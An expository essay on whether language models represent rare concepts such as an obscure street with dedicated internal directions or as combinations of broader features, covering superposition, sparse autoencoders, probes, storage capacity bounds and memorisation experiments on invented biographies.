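# How language models represent rare concepts: dedicated directions or combinations of broader features

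## What it means for a concept to have its own direction or to be a combination

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training on a large body of text gives the model some knowledge of things that the text mentions only a handful of times, such as minor villages, obscure compounds, and people who were in the newspaper once. The model holds this knowledge as numbers, and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have not settled how those numbers represent something rare. Each rare thing may have its own part of the model's internal code, or the model may describe it with parts that it also uses for many other things.

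*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024, can list all the London boroughs and name tens of individual streets in many of them. Suppose one of these is a quiet residential street in Camden. The model might have an internal signal, or feature, that is strong when a text concerns this street and absent otherwise. Or it might have features for "street", "in Camden", "residential" and "Victorian", and represent the street only by all four being strong together. The paper raises this second possibility, suggesting that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City, although Buffalo fits both too. Singling out a London street is much harder, because ten yes-or-no features can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 things, and London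 has far more streets than that. The model would therefore need many broad features, or some quite fine ones, to identify one street by combination, while with dedicated features it would need a separate one for every street.

Here, a concept is anything a text can be about, from a general property such as being French to a particular street. An entity is a concept that refers to one individual thing.

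### Layers, neurons and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; an unusual street name often takes several. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, a layer does this:

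new h = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, which is how the last fragment of a street name can come to carry information about the earlier fragments. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ is a template, and the multiplication measures how well h matches it. In the original design, σ sets negative results to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each resulting number is the output of one neuron, and W₂ determines which vector that neuron adds to the stream. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far.

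The list of numbers for one token at one layer is an activation. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space, and the inner product (multiply entry by entry, then sum) measures how far an activation extends along it. Much of interpretability rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a property by such a direction and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for whatever is present:

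h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason to expect models to store properties as directions. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a property stored this way in a single step, while most other formats would require several. The hypothesis has support but also known exceptions, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

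A neuron is a direction that lies along a coordinate axis. The axes matter in the middle of an MLP because σ acts on each of them separately. No operation singles them out in the residual stream, so it is natural to look for directions at any angle there. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but it has vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is when a model uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced it in small trained networks.

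Any sum of directions is itself a direction. Adding the direction for "German" to the one for "physicist" gives a vector along which we can measure every activation. Finding a direction that tracks German physicists therefore does not show that the model has a dedicated representation of them, meaning a direction that stands for that concept and is not just the sum of the directions for broader ones. Elhage and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to define "feature". They wanted "cat" and "car" to count as features and "cat+car" to count only as a mixture, but found no definition that satisfied them. They worked with the definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they concede is slightly circular. This definition is also awkward for rare concepts, since whether a Camden street is a feature would depend on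 a larger model that may not exist.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most widely used tool for finding directions without deciding in advance what to look for is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations out of a few items from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a strength for each item i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

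ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each item a direction dᵢ and adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths, together with a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could reduce it without using fewer items, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million items on Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 items were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted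 for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

They call the items in the dictionary "features", but "latent" is safer because an item may not match anything the model itself represents. The penalty can cause such a mismatch. Suppose a model represents a German physicist only as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1. Two latents, one for each vector, rebuild the activation with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent along the diagonal rebuilds it equally well with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. If the pair occurs often enough to justify a place in the dictionary, a latent for the combination lowers the loss, even though the model has no direction for the combination beyond the sum. The dictionaries from Claude 3 Sonnet contain a latent for Albert Einstein, but by this reasoning, that doesn't show whether the model represents him as anything more than a combination of "scientist",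 "German" and "famous".

The lack of a latent for a concept is also ambiguous. Templeton and colleagues point out that the reconstruction can still carry information about the concept, since several related latents may together identify it.

### Four codes for sixteen coloured shapes

The possibilities are easier to tell apart in a toy example from neuroscience than in any real model. In 1989 Simon Thorpe considered four codes that a group of neurons, each either on or off, might use to represent sixteen objects (four shapes, each in four colours). *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by a co-author of the superposition work, revisits these codes and draws a different lesson from them.

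The local code has sixteen neurons, one for each object. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes this scheme, with one computing element per entity, as the most straightforward. It is very flexible, though it looks wasteful. It can represent any set of objects at once, such as a red circle and a green square. A neuron in the next layer can also respond to any selection of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.

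The compositional code, which Thorpe calls "semi-local", has four neurons for colours and four for shapes, so a green square activates the "green" and "square" neurons. It uses eight neurons instead of the 16 needed for one per combination, and whatever a later layer learns about green things carries over to green shapes that did not appear in training. However, a single later neuron can't select an arbitrary set of combinations. To respond only to black circles and white triangles, it would need weights for which black + circle and white + triangle both exceed its threshold while black + triangle and white + circle both fall short. No such weights exist, because the two pairs of sums have the same total.

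Representing two objects at once can also be ambiguous, because a red circle with a green square produces the same pattern as a green circle with a red square. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example that if a scene is just the sum of its feature vectors, a duck on a capybara looks identical to a capybara on a duck. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) traces the problem to the connectionists of the 1980s, who found that when separate groups of neurons code x and y, the pattern for two points doesn't show which x belongs with which y.

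The dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns and each object can take one. The patterns for a green square and a green circle need not be similar, so the code can store sixteen unrelated things just as easily. However, a later neuron cannot in general pick out "green" with a weighted sum, and two objects present at once produce an ambiguous pattern. Like the local code, the dense code treats each object as a unit, with a representation for "green square" but none for "green".

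The mixed code again represents colours and shapes separately, but colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes. In Olah's example, neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. The direction A+B represents green, though no single neuron does, and it combines with D+E to represent a green square, just as the two neurons combine in the compositional code.

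Thorpe arranged these codes along a line from local to distributed. Olah objects that they differ in two separate ways, composition and superposition, which compete for the same space. A set of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so m neurons can hold only m features. If the items never occur together, each needs just one pattern, so m neurons can hold 2ᵐ items, although reading them back takes a nonlinear step. Four neurons can thus hold either four features that combine freely or sixteen items that appear one at a time, but not both.

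A network can also compromise between the two. Eight compositional neurons have 256 possible on-off patterns, and single coloured shapes use only 16 of them. Olah calls the unused patterns "holes", and a network can use them to store further features as long as only a few features are active at once. Real text meets this condition because any given sentence leaves out most of what a text could mention.

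The word "distributed" can describe both strategies, which matters for rare concepts. Someone who finds no neuron for a Camden street might report that the model's representation of it is distributed. This could mean that the street has its own direction spread over many shared neurons, or that it has no direction of its own and is a combination of broader features. An SAE with a big enough dictionary might isolate the street's direction in the first case, but there is no street-specific direction to isolate in the second.

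### What a probe can and cannot establish

The simplest way to look for a chosen concept is with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations to predict whether the concept is present. Olah uses the local code to show how a probe can mislead. A linear probe for "red" trained on the sixteen neurons will succeed perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red objects, even though the code has no red feature, only four unrelated units that happen to share a description in English.

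A combination can also be mistaken for a dedicated unit. In the compositional code, a probe for "green square" can add the activations of the green and square neurons and set its threshold at 1.5. If only one object is present, the probe makes no mistakes, even though the code has no unit for green squares.

There are ways to catch both errors. For "red", one can train the probe on three of the four red objects and test it on the fourth, which it will classify correctly with the compositional code but not with the local code. Barez and colleagues describe another common safeguard, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. With the local code it would do no worse, because sixteen separate neurons can fit any labelling of sixteen objects.

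A linear probe can easily succeed on a large representation, even in an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt fed two known quantities through a network with random weights and tried to recover them with a linear readout. With about 100 units, the recovery was already close to perfect, as good as from a trained network. They then ran the prediction backwards and measured how much of the variation in the network's activations the two quantities explained. This was about 20% in the untrained network and over 99% in a suitably trained one. The paper is mainly about vision models, but the argument applies to any network with enough units. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) constructs a simple network in which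 a probe recovers information that, by design, has no effect on the output.

### Four tests for a dedicated representation

No single measurement is enough to determine whether a rare concept has its own direction or is a combination of broader features, so it helps to ask four questions about any proposed representation of the concept, whether it is a neuron, a direction or a latent.

1. Reading: can one unit be read as the concept?
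2. Removal: does taking the unit away remove that concept and only that concept?
3. Activation: does switching the unit on, by itself, bring the concept back?
4. Remainder: is anything left once the broader features have been subtracted?

A unit used to detect a concept should be active only when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity, and measured it by having a stronger model grade samples of the activating text from 0 to 3. The unit should also be active whenever the concept is present, including when the text describes the concept without naming it.

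The usual way to remove a concept is to subtract from each activation h its component along the concept's direction v. If v has length 1, h becomes h − (h·v)v. The key requirement is that this removes only that concept. In the compositional code, removing the direction halfway between green and square erases green squares, but it also halves the greenness of every green circle and gives it a negative amount of "square". In the local code, removing the green-square neuron leaves the other fifteen objects unchanged. Under superposition, directions are only nearly perpendicular, so removing one inevitably does some damage to neighbouring concepts, and the test is how much.

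A failure on this test is harder to interpret than a success. Barez and colleagues note that a model's behavior may not change because the model holds the same information in a second place. Wattenberg and Viégas describe one way this could happen. If attention writes a transformed copy of one token's vector into another token's stream, a concept with the direction v also acquires a second direction Av, an "echo". A dictionary would include both, and removing v would leave Av in place. They consider this a plausible account of what transformers do, but give no evidence that it is common. It would also mean that the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the best one for controlling it.

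In the activation test, the counterpart of removal, a researcher adds the direction to the model's activations while the model processes a neutral text, or copies it in from another run, and checks whether the output shifts toward the concept. A positive result shows that the direction has an effect but not that it is dedicated to the concept, because adding a "green" direction and a "square" direction together also produces a green square.

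Only the remainder test addresses that point. It subtracts whatever the broader features account for from the narrow concept's vector and examines what is left. There is some evidence of this kind for everyday categories. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares vectors for narrower and broader concepts, such as "dog" and "mammal", and reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.72 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 perpendicular). The difference between the two vectors is close to perpendicular to the broader one. By Pythagoras, the broader concept therefore accounts for roughly half the squared length of the narrower one (0.72² ≈ 0.52), and the remainder makes up the other half. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) adds a control, finding the near-perpendicular difference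 in true pairs but not in pairs with a randomly chosen parent.

"Dog" is a very common concept, so this example may not show how models represent rare ones. The remainder also depends on which features were subtracted. What is left of "dog" after subtracting "mammal" might be a direction for dogs, or it might be a combination of "pet", "barks" and "four-legged". A remainder near zero is good evidence for a combination, but subtracting more features might shrink a large one.

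### Identifying a street, storing facts about it and reasoning with it

Arguments about whether a model "has" a concept often run together three things that can come apart.

The least demanding requirement is identity, which means that the model's activations for one street differ reliably from those for every other street. When the name is in the text, this takes almost no extra computation, because the vectors for its tokens enter the residual stream at the start and later layers only add to them. A model could distinguish two invented street names throughout a conversation without storing any facts about either.

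Facts about the street, such as that it has a market or runs north from the canal, must last between conversations. They must therefore be stored in the model's weights, the fixed numbers set by training, because activations exist only while the model processes a text. Barez and colleagues review work that locates much factual recall in the MLPs, whose neurons can act as a kind of lookup table in which each entry pairs a template to match with something to write into the residual stream. The template could match a dedicated direction for the street, a combination of broad features or just the tokens of the street's name, so finding where a fact is stored does not show which of these the model uses.

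In another sense, a model has a concept when it can reason with it. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts. Reusability is the hardest part of this definition to meet. Philosophers who write about neural networks set similar requirements. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists three conditions for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that ordinary probing provides evidence only for the first. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replaces the condition about error with a requirement that the representation help explain behaviour over a range of tasks.

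A model might be able to recite a street in a list but not recognise it from a description, notice that someone has placed it in the wrong borough, or plan a walk along it. Templeton and colleagues give a small example of a concept in use. In their prompt, John says that he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete how he feels. Two latents contributed most to the answer "sad": one for people who want time to themselves, and one for sadness and grief. The second was active before the model had produced any word for sadness, and it helped produce the answer as well as labelling the input.

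A model may use both kinds of representation. It may give a famous street its own direction and represent an obscure one as a combination. A single concept may be a combination in one layer and have its own direction in the next, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works may be only one of several structures representing the same concept. A concept's vector may also be partly shared and partly its own, as the numbers for "dog" and "mammal" suggest. Our Camden street could have a small component of its own on top of large shares of "street" and "Camden". If only that component were removed, we would expect the model to still treat it as a street in Camden but confuse it with a neighboring street.

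## What the mathematics of storage predicts for rare concepts

A Camden street mentioned a few times in a billion words competes with everything else in the training text for the model's limited capacity. For networks simple enough to analyse, researchers have worked out how much giving a feature its own direction helps and harms performance, and when a feature is too rare for the benefit to outweigh the harm.

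### Why a network shares dimensions

The usual starting point is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Its input is a list x of n invented features. Each one is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature i. Training minimises the average of

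I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + I₃(x₃ − x′₃)² + …

where the importance Iᵢ sets the price of an error on feature i.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can give them opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h then indicates feature 1 and a negative h indicates feature 2, and the network errs only when both are present. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the average error for two equally important features that are either 0 or 1, each present with probability p. The error is p if the network drops a feature and 2p² if the features share the dimension. At p = 0.01, these errors are 0.01 and 0.0002.

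Sharing works only because of the ReLU. The best linear readout recovers half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout approaches full recovery as p falls. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the network itself recovers accurately.

Elhage and colleagues trained such networks while varying the frequency and relative importance of the two features. A feature got its own dimension, shared one, or was not represented, and the transitions between these outcomes were sharp.

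When all features are rare, they seldom occur together, so they can share dimensions with little interference. But errors on a feature that is rarer than the rest, such as a street in Camden, seldom add to the loss, so the network gains little by representing it. In another experiment, five features, each present in 5% of inputs, shared two dimensions, and their directions formed a regular pentagon. When the experimenters made one feature rarer, the other four moved into its space. When they made it rarer still, it collapsed to zero and the other four formed two opposite pairs.

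The toy model is seriously limited for studying rare concepts because its features are chosen in advance and are independent of each other. "German physicist" is a feature only if somebody includes it. When the toy network drops a feature, nothing of it remains, but a language model with no direction for a particular street in Camden may still represent it quite well through "street" and "Camden". A dropped feature in the toy model could therefore correspond to a concept that a language model doesn't represent at all, or to one it represents by combining broader features.

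### How the room is divided by frequency

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / [(Wᵢ·W₁)² + (Wᵢ·W₂)² + (Wᵢ·W₃)² + …]

A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction Wᵢ is perpendicular to every other direction, ½ if it belongs to an opposite pair and ⅖ if it is a corner of the pentagon. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. At the optimum, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions with others. A feature keeps a full dimension if its last bit of capacity still reduces the loss by more than this amount, and it gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

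They solve one version exactly. If λ is the marginal value of capacity, the network drops a feature with importance v when v < 2λ/(k − 1) and gives it a full dimension when v > λ. Features between these thresholds share dimensions. Here k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, which is large for features that are usually zero. For a feature that is zero 99% of the time and otherwise takes one of two opposite values, k = 100, so features share dimensions when v is between about λ/50 and λ. If k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions. Adding dimensions lowers λ, so a wider network keeps some features that a narrower one drops. The calculation assumes the same k for all features, so differences in frequency can affect the result only through v.

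Word frequencies in real text roughly follow a power law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) gave a toy model features with this kind of distribution, the i-th most common occurring in proportion to 1/i^α, and added an adjustable training term that shrinks or lengthens the feature vectors. The same network, trained on the same data, kept only the most frequent features when the term shrank the vectors enough, and nearly all features when it lengthened them. In the second case, the frequent features had longer vectors with overlaps of about 1/√m, where m is the network's width, while the rare ones had shorter vectors that overlapped more with others. The well-separated group held about m²/2 features, or 8.4 million for a width of 4,096.

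Liu and colleagues then measured the output layers of four families of open language models, treating each token as a feature. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, as in the toy networks that kept every feature. This is decent evidence that real models use superposition for tokens, but it is little evidence about how they represent streets, because a vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens is far smaller than 8.4 million and the measurement leaves out the middle layers, where a direction for an entity would have to be.

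### How many directions fit

If the network can tolerate larger overlaps, there is room for far more directions. Take two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. Their inner product is zero on average and typically about 1/√d in size, and the probability that it exceeds ε in either direction is at most

2 exp(−dε²/2)

M vectors form fewer than M²/2 pairs. The expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is therefore below

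M² exp(−dε²/2)

As long as this is no more than 1, at least one choice of M vectors has no such pair. Solving for M gives

M = exp(dε²/4)

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.2, the exponent is 4,096 × 0.04 / 4 = 40.96, so M is about 6 × 10¹⁷. But M is very sensitive to ε, and at ε = 0.1 the same formula guarantees only about 28,000 directions.

So a shortage of directions probably wouldn't force a model to represent rare concepts by combination, but noise could. Suppose that 300 features are active, about as many as the latents active per token in Claude 3 Sonnet, all equally strong and in random directions. A readout for an absent feature then picks up interference of typical size √300/√4,096 ≈ 0.27, compared with a signal of 1 for a feature that is present. With a detection threshold of 0.5, about 3% of absent features would register as present, which for a million features means around 30,000 false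 positives per token.

Better decoders need less width to read the active features. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can read every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number active at once. A decoder that searches for a sparse combination needs a width only roughly proportional to that number. With either decoder, the number of candidate features can grow exponentially with the width, so width mainly limits how many features can be active together.

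### Why the model cannot compute with all of them

A layer also has to compute new features from old ones, for example by turning on "physicist from Ulm" when "physicist" and "from Ulm" are both present. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that this takes many more neurons than representing the same number of features. Suppose we want one architecture whose weights can be set to compute any ordered list of M pairwise ANDs. Each list needs its own setting of the weights, and there are at least M! lists, so the weights must hold about M log₂ M bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, and each holds only a few bits, so M can be at most about n²/log n. For n = 4,096 this is about 1.4 million, ignoring constant factors, compared with the 6 × 10¹⁷ directions that fit.

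The bound applies to arbitrary lists, and a list with some regularity can require less storage. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct a layer that computes the ANDs of all pairs of m features with only about √m neurons, up to logarithmic factors, provided few features are active at once. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons that take input from both "German" and "physicist" shows whether a text is about a German physicist. The logarithmic factors can be large, though. In a simpler version of the construction, the width includes a factor of about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, by Shi and colleagues' estimate.

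Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes these ANDs readable, which is another reason a probe can succeed on an untrained network.

### Identity is cheap but a birthday is not

The difference between regular and arbitrary combinations matters a great deal for rare entities. Ten yes-or-no features can tell apart at most 1,024 entities, and twenty can, in the best case, give each of a million people a unique profile. In general, N entities need about log₂ N such features.

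Real attributes are less efficient than this. With twenty random attributes, most people share a profile with somebody else, and it takes about forty to make it likely that every profile is unique. An attribute that is true of only 1% of people provides about 0.08 bits on average, so telling everyone apart takes at least 250 of them. A large model has far more broad features than that, and it can identify an obscure physicist by a combination of them, without a feature for that physicist.

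A birthday, by contrast, can't be inferred from a general profile. Knowing that someone was a pilot in the First World War narrows down the year of birth but not the day. Specifying one of 365 days takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits, so storing the birthdays of a million people takes about 8.5 million bits. Experiments on memorisation deliberately use facts that can't be inferred. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), a study of small transformers trained on synthetic biographies, draws each person's birth city from 200 options independently of their name, which comes to 7.64 bits per person.

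The weights have to store those bits and tie them to one person. This doesn't require a dedicated direction for that person, because the weights could tie the birthday to the person's combination of broad features, as long as that combination is unique. How well this works depends on how the lookup operates.

### How an MLP can work as a lookup table

The simplest lookup table is a single matrix. Give every subject x a vector eₓ and every answer y a vector u_y, and for each fact add the product of the answer's vector and the subject's vector:

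W = u_f(1) e₁ᵀ + u_f(2) e₂ᵀ + u_f(3) e₃ᵀ + …

where f(x) is the answer for subject x. Multiplying W by eₓ returns the right answer's vector at full strength, plus every other stored answer in proportion to how much its subject overlaps with x. The output is the answer whose vector fits the result best. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that with random vectors such a d × d matrix can store almost d² associations, up to logarithmic factors. With exactly perpendicular vectors it can store only d. For random Gaussian vectors, *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a sharp threshold beyond which storage fails.

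Now suppose that the subjects' vectors are profiles of twenty attributes, each coded as +1 or −1 and scaled to length 1. Two people who differ in one attribute overlap by 18/20 = 0.9, so a query for one person's birthday also returns the other's at 90% strength. If a fifth of each vector's squared length came from a component that no one else shares, the overlap would fall to 0.72. This gives some reason to expect an entity-specific component in addition to the shared ones, at least for entities with close neighbours and facts worth keeping apart.

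A fact usually involves a relation as well, as in (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Attention can bring the subject and the relation together, and an MLP can then look up the answer. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, give perhaps the simplest explicit design. It has three neurons for every pair of a subject and an answer, one to recover each member of the triple from the other two. The neuron that recovers the answer matches the subject's vector plus the vectors of all relations that connect the pair, and writes the answer's vector. Given Curie and "born in", the Curie–Warsaw neuron matches both and receives an input of 2. Other neurons match at most one and receive 1 or 0. Each neuron squares its input, and the contributions add up to 4 for Warsaw and 2 for every other city.

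This works only if all vectors are perpendicular and no two subjects share an answer under the same relation. It is also very inefficient, since a million subjects and a million answers would take 3 × 10¹² neurons. The version by Nichani and colleagues uses random vectors, and its parameter count grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. It assumes that different relations have separate sets of answers, so the same answer cannot be both a president and a capital.

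Both designs assume that each subject arrives at the MLP with its own vector, perpendicular or nearly perpendicular to the others. That assumption is what is in dispute, so the designs can't serve as evidence that a language model gives a rare person a dedicated direction. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption. Its MLP encodes each subject as a short code and expands the code into the answer, and it works for almost any set of subject vectors, so an overlap of 0.9 between them is no obstacle in principle. A network that can store any assignment of V possible answers to K subjects still needs on the order of K log V parameters.

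### Storing the answers in the subject's own vector

Another way to store arbitrary facts undermines the idea that they need a dedicated direction. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) has the model learn its embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the model. In the paper's construction, a subject's embedding is a sum of vectors for its answers, such as one for the birthplace and one for the occupation. The MLP only selects the part of the sum that answers the question, and stores no facts about any subject. For N subjects and R relations, 6R log N + 1 dimensions are enough, which is under 2,000 for a million people and sixteen relations.

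Trained models showed a similar pattern. In experiments with random facts about 4,096 subjects, a one-layer transformer handling sixteen relations needed at least 512 dimensions when its embeddings stayed random, but only 128 when it could learn them. Ravfogel and colleagues then invented new facts, computed embeddings to match and left the MLP unchanged. The model answered many of the new questions correctly without retraining. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports capacity measurements that agree with this scaling.

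The embedding table still stores these bits, with a separate row for every subject. But the activation is compositional even for arbitrary facts, since the vector for "born on 14 March" is the same for everyone born on that day. Entity-specific weights can therefore produce an activation with no entity-specific direction.

But an obscure person's name usually takes several tokens, so the table has no row for that person. Earlier layers would have to assemble the sum from the name, which is another lookup. Ravfogel and colleagues found that answers are linearly readable at the last token of a name in real models. On Wikipedia facts that the models knew, a linear map picked out the first token of the right answer 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. This fits their account, but they did not test in those models whether the readable part produces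 the answer.

### What to expect for a rare concept

Under the budget rule, features for "street" and "Camden" are worth representing because they reduce the loss on thousands of other texts. A direction for our Camden street alone would reduce the loss only by what those features leave unexplained, and only in the few texts that mention it. We should therefore expect a model to use shared features for almost everything about the street that follows from its kind and location, and to do so more completely the rarer the street is.

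Storing arbitrary facts about a street, such as the year one of its houses burned down, requires weights specific to that street. The mathematics doesn't determine whether those weights would be triggered by a component used only for that street, a combination of shared features or the tokens of its name. If such a component exists, the power-law results suggest that it will be short and overlap with many others, which would make it hard to find.

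There should also be a frequency below which the model retains nothing specific, and this threshold should be lower in larger models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, evaluated 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and found such a pattern. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in recall across sixteen models. They relate this to superposition, where frequency strengthens the signal and size reduces the noise. But we would expect the same trend if every fact had its own entry in a lookup table, so the result doesn't favour one kind of representation over the other.

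Failures may be more informative. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave their networks too few dimensions, 78–84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. In the case they compared, the share was about half as large in networks with frozen random embeddings and similar accuracy. Nichani and colleagues found a different error in a simplified model, which early in training answers from the relation alone. A language model trained on too little text about a person might likewise give a plausible date that isn't specific to that person.

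These results don't determine what a given trained model does. Liu and colleagues made the same network keep or drop its rare features by changing one term in the training procedure. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover 512 features and found solutions with the same loss but very different internals. In one, 503 features each had exactly one neuron that responded to nothing else, while networks trained with a lower learning rate spread most features over shared neurons. When feature frequencies followed a power law, the rarest features were the last to get their own neurons, and the networks were still adding these neurons long after the loss had levelled off. The loss therefore gives almost no indication of whether a network has learned its rarest features or how it represents them.

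## How often a fact must be seen before a model stores it

Researchers can find out what a model has stored about rare entities more directly than by looking at the training loss. They write biographies of invented people, train a model from scratch on them, and test which details it can supply. Because the details are random, a model that gets many of them right must have stored them.

### Invented people and two bits per parameter

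The best-known capacity figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, one part of a series of controlled experiments. Each person in their data has one of 160 million possible names, a pronoun and six attributes, with the following numbers of equally likely values:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
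| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | fixed by the employer | 0 |

The details come to 47.6 bits per person. The city of work adds nothing because it is always the location of the employer's headquarters. A program turns the details into six sentences, choosing from about 50 templates for each, and shuffles the sentences. A person's biography therefore rarely appears twice with the same wording.

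To measure what a model has learned, Allen-Zhu and Li subtract its remaining uncertainty from the information in the data:

bits stored = N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible profiles, about 2.1 × 10¹⁴. The model's average loss is p₁ on a full name and p₂ on a full set of attribute values. Each profile counts for the full 47.6 bits if the model has learned them all (p₂ = 0), and for none if it gives every possible profile equal probability (p₂ = ln S₀). Even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next, so p₁ is at least ln N, and each name counts for at most log₂(N₀/N) bits, or about 7.3 for a million people.

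The models used the GPT-2 design, had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and were trained on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. After each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When a data set required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned it almost perfectly. The depth and width of the model, the number of attributes per person, and the length of each attribute's value made little difference.

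At this rate, storing one person among a million takes about 55 bits, or 27 parameters. A single neuron in a GPT-2 layer of width 768 has 1,536 weights, half incoming and half outgoing. The smallest standard GPT-2 model has 124 million parameters but only about 37,000 MLP neurons, so at full capacity it would store more than four million people, over a hundred for every neuron. A model this full has too few neurons to dedicate one to each person, but it could still represent each person with a separate direction, since many directions can share the same neurons.

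### What changes at 100 exposures

With only 100 exposures per fact, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter, so each person took up twice as many parameters. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording, and a single pass through a large body of text can provide many. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. In that much text, 100 exposures is one mention per 150 billion tokens. A Camden street mentioned three times per billion tokens would appear 45,000 times, although very few of those mentions might give the year one of its houses burned down.

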